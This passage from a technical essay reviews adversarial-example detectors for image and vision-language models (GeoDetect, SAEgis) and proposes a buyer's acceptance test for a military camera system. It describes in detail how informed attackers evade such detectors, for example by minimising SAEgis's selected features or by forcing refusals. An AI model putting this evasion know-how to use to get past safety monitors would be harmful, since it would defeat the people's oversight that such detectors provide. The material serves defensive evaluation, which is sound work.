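| ALBEF | 1.00 → 0.51 | 0.99 → 0.72 | 0.95 → 0.72 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| TCL | 0.96 → 0.51 | 0.98 → 0.74 | 0.91 → 0.77 | 0.89 → 0.89 |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that GeoDetect still reliably distinguishes altered pictures from clean ones. Their k-NN figures contradict this, since every AUC is below 0.75 and two are barely better than guessing. LID did better in most cases, but its lowest AUC, 0.32, is far worse than guessing.

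LID's better results may be due to a weak attack. LID's AUC on Flickr30k rose from 0.74 to 0.90 when the attack on ALBEF's merged representation took LID into account. Knowing about the detector should never make an attacker easier to catch, because an informed attacker can always use the uninformed attack. LID is hard to attack by gradient descent because a small step can change which pictures count as neighbours. The fixed weight of 0.1 may also suit only one of the two scores. The before and after figures for ALBEF and TCL are not strictly comparable, since the adaptive tests used batches of 32 clean pictures instead of 64.

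The second test uses selective gradient descent, which alternates between fooling the model and lowering the detector's score. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues consider this a stronger test and describe GeoDetect as robust to it. But they also called GeoDetect robust after the first test, in which the k-NN score fell to 0.51, so their verdict alone is weak evidence.

A stricter tester would first increase the number of attack steps. If the stated step size of 1.25 is on the 0–255 scale, ten steps can move a pixel to the edge of the perturbation budget and only about halfway back to its original value. An attack that alternates between two goals would have about five steps for each. With hundreds of steps, the tester could also average the detector's gradient over many clean batches, so that the attack's success does not depend on a single batch.

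The first test also left out KDE and the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance should be the easiest of the four to attack, because it has a smooth gradient and uses a fixed mean and covariance instead of a random batch. Another useful attack would copy the embedding of an ordinary picture, as Zhang and colleagues did. The tester should then report how many altered pictures fooled the model and passed the detector, with the detector set to a 1% false-positive rate.

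Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) later tested all four scores in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, generating new attacks against each detector and using CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder. Averaged over three kinds of attack, the AUCs were between 0.66 and 0.69 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.65 and 0.75 on STL-10. Against unaware attackers, all four scores had reached 1.00 on CIFAR-10 in GeoDetect's own test of CLIP with ResNet-50. Vashagh and Razavi-Far were introducing a rival detector and describe the informed attack only briefly, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but they are consistent with the drop in GeoDetect's own k-NN results.

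### A detector built on sparse features

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) introduces a detector called SAEgis. It uses sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that represent another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. In SAEgis, the set has 32,768 features, and up to 64 can be active for each image patch. The designers trained autoencoders at several layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open vision-language model, using 500,000 ordinary samples and no adversarial examples.

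SAEgis then selects features that respond to attacks. A feature's score on a picture is its strongest activation multiplied by log(1 + the number of patches where it is active). SAEgis averages each feature's scores separately over 800 clean pictures and 100 altered ones, and keeps the 256 features whose average rises most from clean to altered. To judge a new picture, it computes the average number of these features active per patch and flags the picture if that number exceeds a threshold. The best version averages this number across three layers.

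The threshold is the count that only 2% of clean pictures exceed, so setting it requires no attacks. But the designers used only 100 clean pictures, so the threshold depends on the two or three highest counts. Even if later clean pictures come from the same source, about one in eight thresholds set this way would flag at least 5% of them.

The tests used two collections of general images and one of medical images, with 100 clean and 100 altered pictures in each test. When the features, threshold and test pictures all came from the same collection, the three-layer version caught 97.0% of attacks on average. When the test pictures came from another collection, it caught 96.2%, but false alarms rose sharply in some cases. They were worst when the designers prepared SAEgis on medical images and tested it on general ones. It caught every attack, but only 81.9% of the pictures it flagged were altered.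 This means it must have flagged about 22 of the 100 clean pictures, eleven times the target rate. An operator could reset the threshold using their own clean pictures, though a higher threshold might miss more attacks.

To test SAEgis on unseen attacks, the designers chose the features using an older attack, SSA-CWA, and ran the detector on two newer ones, M-Attack and FOA-Attack. The three-layer version caught 90% to 99% of them. A version that used only the layer that passes the picture to the language model caught 28% to 58%. The two newer attacks activate nearly the same features in the first layer, so they hardly count as two separate tests.

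### Why an unseen attack is not an informed one

All three attacks were designed only to fool the vision-language model, and the paper reports no test by an attacker who knew about SAEgis. M-Attack was new to SAEgis, but it was not optimized to avoid the 256 features. The test therefore shows that different attacks leave similar traces when they are not designed to avoid doing so, but leaves open whether an attack could avoid them.

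An informed attacker could add the total activation of SAEgis's 256 features to the loss and minimise it, since the count of active features has no useful gradient. The designers plan to release the autoencoders' weights, so an attacker who did not know which features SAEgis uses could repeat the selection. In one test, ten altered pictures and 800 clean ones were enough to find a reasonably good set. The attack might still fail if fooling the model requires activating those features, but only an adaptive attack can test that.

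The two kinds of test can be compared on Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own detector. The detector measures how well a picture matches 70 general phrases, such as names of animals and vehicles, and how much the matches change when the picture is slightly shifted or blurred. A small network then classifies the results. The table gives the detector's AUC with a ViT-B/16 encoder. The flow attack moves pixels slightly instead of changing their colours.

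| Data and attack | Trained on the same attack | Trained only on projected gradient descent | Attacker knows the detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, C&W | 0.996 | 0.904 | 0.786 |
| CIFAR-10, flow | 0.999 | 0.966 | 0.769 |
| STL-10, C&W | 0.982 | 0.934 | 0.814 |
| STL-10, flow | 0.995 | 0.923 | 0.841 |

In every row, the AUC fell further when the attacker knew about the detector than when the attack was just new to the detector. The last column comes from a separate experiment, so small differences may have other causes.

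Tests on unseen attacks are still useful because many real attackers will send pictures made with public tools and know nothing about the detector. But even these attackers can try again. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can test variants through a programming interface or a private account and publish only one that works. If a detector has a 97% chance of catching each variant, independently of the others, an attacker has an even chance of getting at least one past it in 23 tries.

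## What a buyer's acceptance test of a detector should require

In these cases, designers measured most of the detection rates themselves, and many of the rates fell sharply when someone else ran the test. A buyer therefore needs an acceptance test that the seller neither designs nor runs. For example, a defense ministry might be buying a camera system that recognises military vehicles and flags suspicious images for a human reviewer.

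Researchers have already published most of the advice this buyer needs. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) compiled a long checklist from mistakes they had seen in earlier evaluations. They warn readers not to follow it blindly, because a completely ineffective defense could satisfy every item. A contract that only lists the attacks to run has the same weakness, so it should also give skilled testers time and access, and state how the buyer will count the results.

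### The written threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They also hold attackers to the stated limits. If a designer claims robustness to changes up to an L2 distance of 1.5, a larger change that fools the system doesn't refute the claim. This rule is fair to the designer, but it makes it risky for a buyer to let the seller choose the limit.

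The buyer should base the budget on what an attacker could plausibly do. The budget should cover more than one distance measure, because a detector trained on attacks limited by one measure may miss attacks limited by another, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier did.

The threat model must also specify what the attacker knows. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) list what a designer might reveal or withhold: the network's architecture and weights, the training method and data, any randomness at test time, and the ability to send queries. They find a threat model convincing only if the attacker knows at least the architecture and training method and can send queries.

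For a white-box test, Carlini and colleagues let the defender keep only a small secret that is easy to replace if it leaks and that an attacker can't work out by querying the system. The secret value in Blacklight's hash function probably meets both conditions. Blacklight's similarity threshold and the honeypot's signature don't, since an attacker can estimate them.

### A frozen system at a fixed threshold

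Testers can design an adaptive attack only for a finished defense, so the seller has to deliver the complete system before testing begins. Carlini and colleagues ask for the same trained model that the designer evaluated, with a single command that runs the whole defense on an input. The camera system should be delivered as a frozen version that includes the classifier, the detector, the image processing and every threshold. A stateful detector also needs fixed rules for storing and clearing queries.

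The testers should attack the version that will run in the field, because compressing a network to fit smaller hardware can change its answers. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) lists mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets among the causes of false confidence in robustness tests.

The seller also has to fix the detector's threshold before seeing any attack results. *MechAudit-40* (2026), which describes how to audit language models for 40 kinds of attack, requires testers to set thresholds on separate data and freeze them before scoring the final attacks. For the camera system, the buyer should check the false-positive rate on clean images from its own cameras, because a threshold that suits one source of images may not suit another, as the tests of SAEgis showed.

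The 1% false-positive rate that Carlini and Wagner suggested is still a sensible starting point. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors for prompts that try to get around a language model's safety rules, uses a 5% rate for comparison with earlier work and adds a 1% rate as closer to real use, because false alarms take up analysts' time. When attacks are rare, even a 1% rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones, so the buyer should estimate the number of false alarms per day before choosing a rate.

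Sellers may not have a false-positive rate ready for the threshold their detector uses. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) surveyed defenses for AI systems that look up documents before answering, where an attacker may have planted false documents. Twelve of the defenses had no published false-positive rate at the threshold they use.

### The attacks, in order

Testers should begin with attacks on the classifier alone, because these take little work and a detector that fails against them needs no further testing. Ma, Li and colleagues' 2018 detector, which uses local intrinsic dimensionality, would have failed at this stage. Its designers' own adaptive attack had not defeated it, but Athalye and colleagues found that it missed high-confidence adversarial examples even when the attacker ignored the detector.

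A seller should get no credit for passing this test against unaware attackers. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to an unaware attacker an "absolute bare-minimum". They add that Carlini and Wagner included such attackers in a 2017 paper only to show that some defenses failed even against them. Carlini and Wagner regretted not making this clear, and asked later designers not to cite the paper as support for testing only against unaware attackers.

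Next, people independent of the seller should run joint attacks. They should work out why existing attacks might fail against this detector, then adapt them. They should also include attacks that the designer did not use in training, because the detector may have learned to resist only the ones used. Running several near-identical attacks adds little. Vashagh and Razavi-Far ask testers to attack each detector directly, check that every altered image stays within the budget, and report how often the attacks succeed.

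The contract should not limit the attack to a small number of steps. Athalye and colleagues argue that artificial limits on an attacker's computing power are meaningless. In one case they studied, the defense randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. The strongest attack Xie and colleagues, who proposed the defense, had tried left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over those choices and reduced the accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

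The test should then include transfer and query attacks. For transfer attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend a substitute as similar to the real system as possible, such as the same classifier without the defense. They also suggest trying an adversarially trained classifier as the substitute, and using attacks that fool several substitutes at once. For query attacks, they recommend at least one that works without the gradient and one that uses only the classifier's output labels. Testers need a generous query limit, since such attacks can take more than 100,000 queries.

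Query attacks are the main test of a stateful detector. For a single-input detector, they are mostly a check on the joint attacks, because a tester who can use the gradient should do better than one who can't.

The buyer must repeat the test after every change. If the seller repairs the detector after seeing the attacks, rerunning the old attacks shows only that the repair stops them. Athalye and colleagues require a new attack that takes the repair into account, and compare this final attack to evaluating a model on its test data. The testers should also use new images, because the seller may have adjusted the system to the old ones.

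### Scoring each input by its most successful attack

Suppose the testers attack 100 images with two methods. One method beats the system on images 1 to 30, and the other beats it on images 21 to 50. The seller could report that neither attack succeeded more than 30% of the time, yet 50 images are vulnerable. An attacker with a copy of the system can try both methods and send whichever altered image works.

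Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each input by its most successful attack. For a system with a detector, this gives

score = mean over inputs x of [ min over attacks a of s(a, x) ],

where s(a, x) is 0 if attack a produces a wrong label that the detector accepts, and 1 otherwise. In the example, the score is 50%. Taking the average for each attack and then choosing the lowest average would give 70%. Carlini and colleagues say that the two results are often close in practice, but the testers already have the data for the stricter one. It also gives two competing sellers a fair comparison when one detector is better against one attack and the other against another.

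### Signs that an attack failed for technical reasons

When an attack fails, the detector may be good or the attack may have gone wrong. Athalye and colleagues give five signs that the gradient has misled the attack:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to the model succeeds more often than one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
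- Random changes within the budget fool the system where the gradient attack did not. The tester may need 100,000 or more random changes per image to check this.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The second sign appeared in thermometer encoding, a defense that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Small changes to a pixel usually leave the row unchanged, so the gradient is no use to an attacker. The designers combined this with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their own white-box attack. But adversarial examples built on another model had reduced accuracy to 67%, so the white-box attack was clearly not the best available. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial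 training without the encoding.

An attacker who can change an image without limit can turn it into an ordinary photograph of another class. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate accepts about 99% of such photographs, so an unlimited attack on both the classifier and the detector should succeed nearly every time.

A larger budget can also make an unaware attack easier to detect, because the attack uses the whole budget and leaves clearer traces. Its success rate may then genuinely fall as the budget grows. Such a fall is a warning sign only in a joint attack, because that attack could have used a smaller change. Testers can prevent such falls in their results by counting an image as beaten at one budget if any attack beat it at a smaller one.

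Carlini and colleagues add further checks on the attack. Doubling the number of steps should not produce more successes; if it does, the attack stopped too early. An attack on a randomised defense should succeed once the tester fixes the random values. A new attack should also work against a defense that others have already broken, and the honeypot or the log-odds test would be suitable for this check.

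### How many inputs to test

Suppose the testers attack n independent inputs and none of the attacks succeeds. The true success rate p could still be above zero. The probability of seeing no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If the attack succeeds on none of 300 inputs, the upper bound on its success rate is 0.99%. With no successes, 100 inputs give a bound of about 3%, and a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000. Five successes in 300 would raise the bound to about 3.5%.

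The inputs must be independent. Three hundred frames from one video of one tank give little evidence of how the detector performs on other tanks, so the ministry should count scenes or vehicles rather than frames.

The bound also applies only to the attacks that the testers tried. Testing Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on the dropout detector with more images would not have revealed their second attack, which was much more successful. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about random testing, noting that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

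A certified detector is an exception. If the seller can prove that no change within the budget can cause any of 300 randomly chosen images to be misclassified and still pass the detector, the 1% bound covers every attack within the budget.

Testing for false alarms requires a larger sample because the buyer wants to confirm a rate that is low but not zero. With 10,000 independent clean images, the testers can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% only if the detector flags 83 or fewer. With 300, they can conclude this only if it flags none. *MechAudit-40* allows testers to report results at a 0.1% false-positive rate only if they have enough harmless examples to measure it.

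### When the attacker wants a refusal

An enemy may be able to move a tank past the camera by making the system refuse to label it, if nobody looks at the image in time. The system doesn't have to call the tank a lorry, so for this attack the testers ignore the classifier and maximise the detector's score on images of real targets. The tests of CCAT showed that the changes to the images can be very small.

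Robust accuracy with detection doesn't penalise these refusals, so the ministry needs a score that depends on what happens after a refusal and how long that takes. One suitable measure is the share of real targets that either the classifier or the reviewer classifies correctly before a deadline.

Suppose the camera system handles 3,000 ordinary images an hour and flags 1% of them, or 30. One reviewer spends 30 seconds on each flagged image, so they can check 120 an hour. In the same hour, an attacker alters the images of 300 real targets, all of which the system would otherwise label correctly. The figures in the table are invented and assume the reviewer is always right and takes the newest image first.

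| Attacker's aim | Accepted, wrong label | Refused | Accepted, right label | Robust accuracy with detection | Right answer in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong label | 6 | 54 | 240 | 98% | 98% |
| Refusal | 0 | 270 | 30 | 100% | 46% |

The first attack produces 84 flagged images, and the reviewer can check all of them. The second produces 300, of which the reviewer can check only 40%. The reviewer then identifies 108 of the 270 refused targets, so the system and the reviewer together identify 138 of the 300 in time. If the reviewer took the images in order of arrival instead, 180 would be waiting at the end of the hour, and the last of these would wait another 90 minutes.

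The testers can't calculate this score one image at a time, because each refusal delays the other images. They need to run the attack at a realistic rate with the planned number of reviewers, and time the answers. They should also report refusals of real targets, which may let an enemy through, separately from refusals of ordinary traffic, which mainly waste time.

The test should also cover refusals when no attacker is present. Carlini and colleagues point out that in some settings a system is allowed to refuse adversarial examples but must still correctly classify images with ordinary noise. For a military camera, that would include images degraded by dust, rain or a poor signal.

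### What official documents ask for

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) already supports several of these steps. It sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled systems. Operational testing will measure performance, including robustness against adversarial inputs. Live-fire testing, which covers how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is, must include evasion, meaning deliberate attempts to deceive the AI.

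Under the manual, testers must use independent data that they do not share with the developers. They also help the program manager write contracts that give the testers access to the training data and the models, including the trained parameters. Operational tests must measure response time, how much work the system can handle, and the user's ability to react to unexpected behaviour. The program manager must also set criteria for further testing after the system enters service.

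The manual's procedures set no requirements for detectors of adversarial inputs, for refusals or for false-positive rates. The manual suggests accuracy, precision and recall as measures. For a detector, precision is the share of flagged images that are adversarial, so it depends on how many attacks the test contains. The manual also excludes generative AI, so it probably doesn't cover a chatbot that answers questions about pictures.

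The department's manuals say what it requires, and its guidebooks are meant to fill in such details (Jordan and Sparrow, *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, 2025). The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes adversarial testing and continuous testing among its methods. A web page from the same office, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging". *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023) calls the evaluation of machine-learning models' vulnerabilities a gap in current practice.

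Staffing may also be a problem. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a slide deck from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), describes guidance meant to help testers without AI expertise reach roughly an 80–90% solution. That may be enough for ordinary performance tests, but a joint attack needs specialists, because a real attacker will look for whatever the testers missed.

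The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) requires projects to define performance targets for the setting in which they will use the AI. They must show that the system meets these targets, with confidence that matches the risk of failure. They must also define and demonstrate how the system responds to reasonably expected inputs outside its intended design, which seems to include what it does after refusing an input.

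The British document also says designs should limit an adversary's opportunities for attack as far as reasonably practicable, and projects must report the remaining known vulnerabilities to the person who owns the risk. That report would include a detector's failures in a joint attack. Part 2 contains a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, but the web page *Supporting Resources* says it is not currently available to the public.

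A buyer can write the threat model using terms from *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks and defenses from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2025 edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues) is meant to establish a common language that can inform other standards and future practice guides. When NIST announced an earlier edition, it warned that developers had no foolproof defense against such attacks.

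### The case against full white-box tests

Sellers can reasonably object that these tests cost too much, because specialists in adaptive attacks are scarce and each new detector may need a new attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models and found lower robustness than claimed in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. A cheap, automatic test can therefore expose many exaggerated claims about classifiers. But it doesn't include attacks designed to evade a detector, as the tests of Karkar and colleagues' detector and USAD showed.

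The seller can also reduce the cost by delivering working code. Carlini and colleagues report that, in the study of 2018 defenses, rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as attacking them. Carlini broke the honeypot within hours using the designers' code. Some detectors will take longer to break, but a buyer who runs the cheap tests first pays for specialists only when a detector passes them.

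The second objection is that white-box tests are unrealistic. An enemy may never obtain the weights and, although it can paint a tank, can't set each pixel in the camera's image. According to a description of a US military research program, reposted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *SABER Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* (2025), researchers have typically tested attacks under relatively "pristine control".

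Carlini and colleagues accept that limits on pixel changes match real threats poorly, but argue that a system which fails under these limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. That seems too strong for a camera whose images the enemy can't edit, because dust, distance and changing light may destroy a precisely calculated pattern, but it is much more convincing for a system that accepts uploaded files. For the camera, the ministry should add physical tests and treat the white-box result as a warning about what a better-equipped enemy might do. Keeping the weights secret is weak protection, since attacks transfer between models and an enemy may capture the equipment.

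The third objection is secrecy. A seller may fear losing trade secrets, and a ministry may fear that a written account of successful attacks will reach an enemy. These concerns justify testing at a secure site, restricting the report and controlling the attack code, but they don't justify skipping the test. The US manual already calls for contracts to provide access to trained parameters, and Carlini and colleagues take from cryptography the rule that a defense should not depend on keeping its design secret. If a seller still refuses access, the ministry can run only query and transfer attacks, and it should record that it has no evidence of how the detector performs against an attacker who knows the system.

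### A sample acceptance clause

The pass marks have to be achievable. Under attack at 4/255, even the most robust ImageNet classifier in RobustBench's July 2026 results mislabels about 21% of the images it had labelled correctly. A contract that allowed no such errors at this budget would probably leave the ministry without a supplier.

The following clause is an illustration for the camera system. The numbers are invented, and a real buyer would have to choose its own.

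1. Attacker. The attacker has the code, trained parameters and training data, but not the random values that the system draws while running. They may change an image by up to 4/255 in L∞ distance or, in separate tests, up to 2.0 in L2 distance. They may aim for a wrong label or a refusal.
2. Frozen system. The seller delivers the version that will enter service, with all thresholds set, and changes nothing until the test ends.
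3. Clean images. The buyer supplies 10,000 independent images that the seller has never seen. The detector flags at most 83, and the system accepts and correctly labels at least 9,000.
4. First screen. Testers attack the classifier alone, using 300 images of real targets from different scenes, all of which the system labels correctly before the attack. If the system accepts a wrong label on more than 15, it fails and the test ends.
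5. Informed attacks. Testers independent of the seller have 30 working days to run joint, transfer and query attacks on 300 new images chosen in the same way. An image counts as lost if any attack within the budget produces a wrong label that the system accepts. The system passes if it loses at most 60, which puts the 95% upper bound at about 24% for the attacks tried.
6. Forced refusals. Testers alter the 300 images from item 5 to cause refusals and send them within one hour, mixed with ordinary traffic and with the planned number of reviewers on duty. The right answer arrives within two minutes for at least 240.
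7. Checks on the attacks. A pass does not count until joint attacks with no limit on the change succeed on at least 297 of the 300 images, and doubling the number of steps at the agreed budget adds no more than 3 losses. If either check fails, the testers receive another 10 working days to improve the attacks.
8. Changes. After any change to the classifier, detector, thresholds, image processing or review procedure, the seller's pass lapses. The testers then repeat items 2 to 7 with new images and attacks designed for the changed system.
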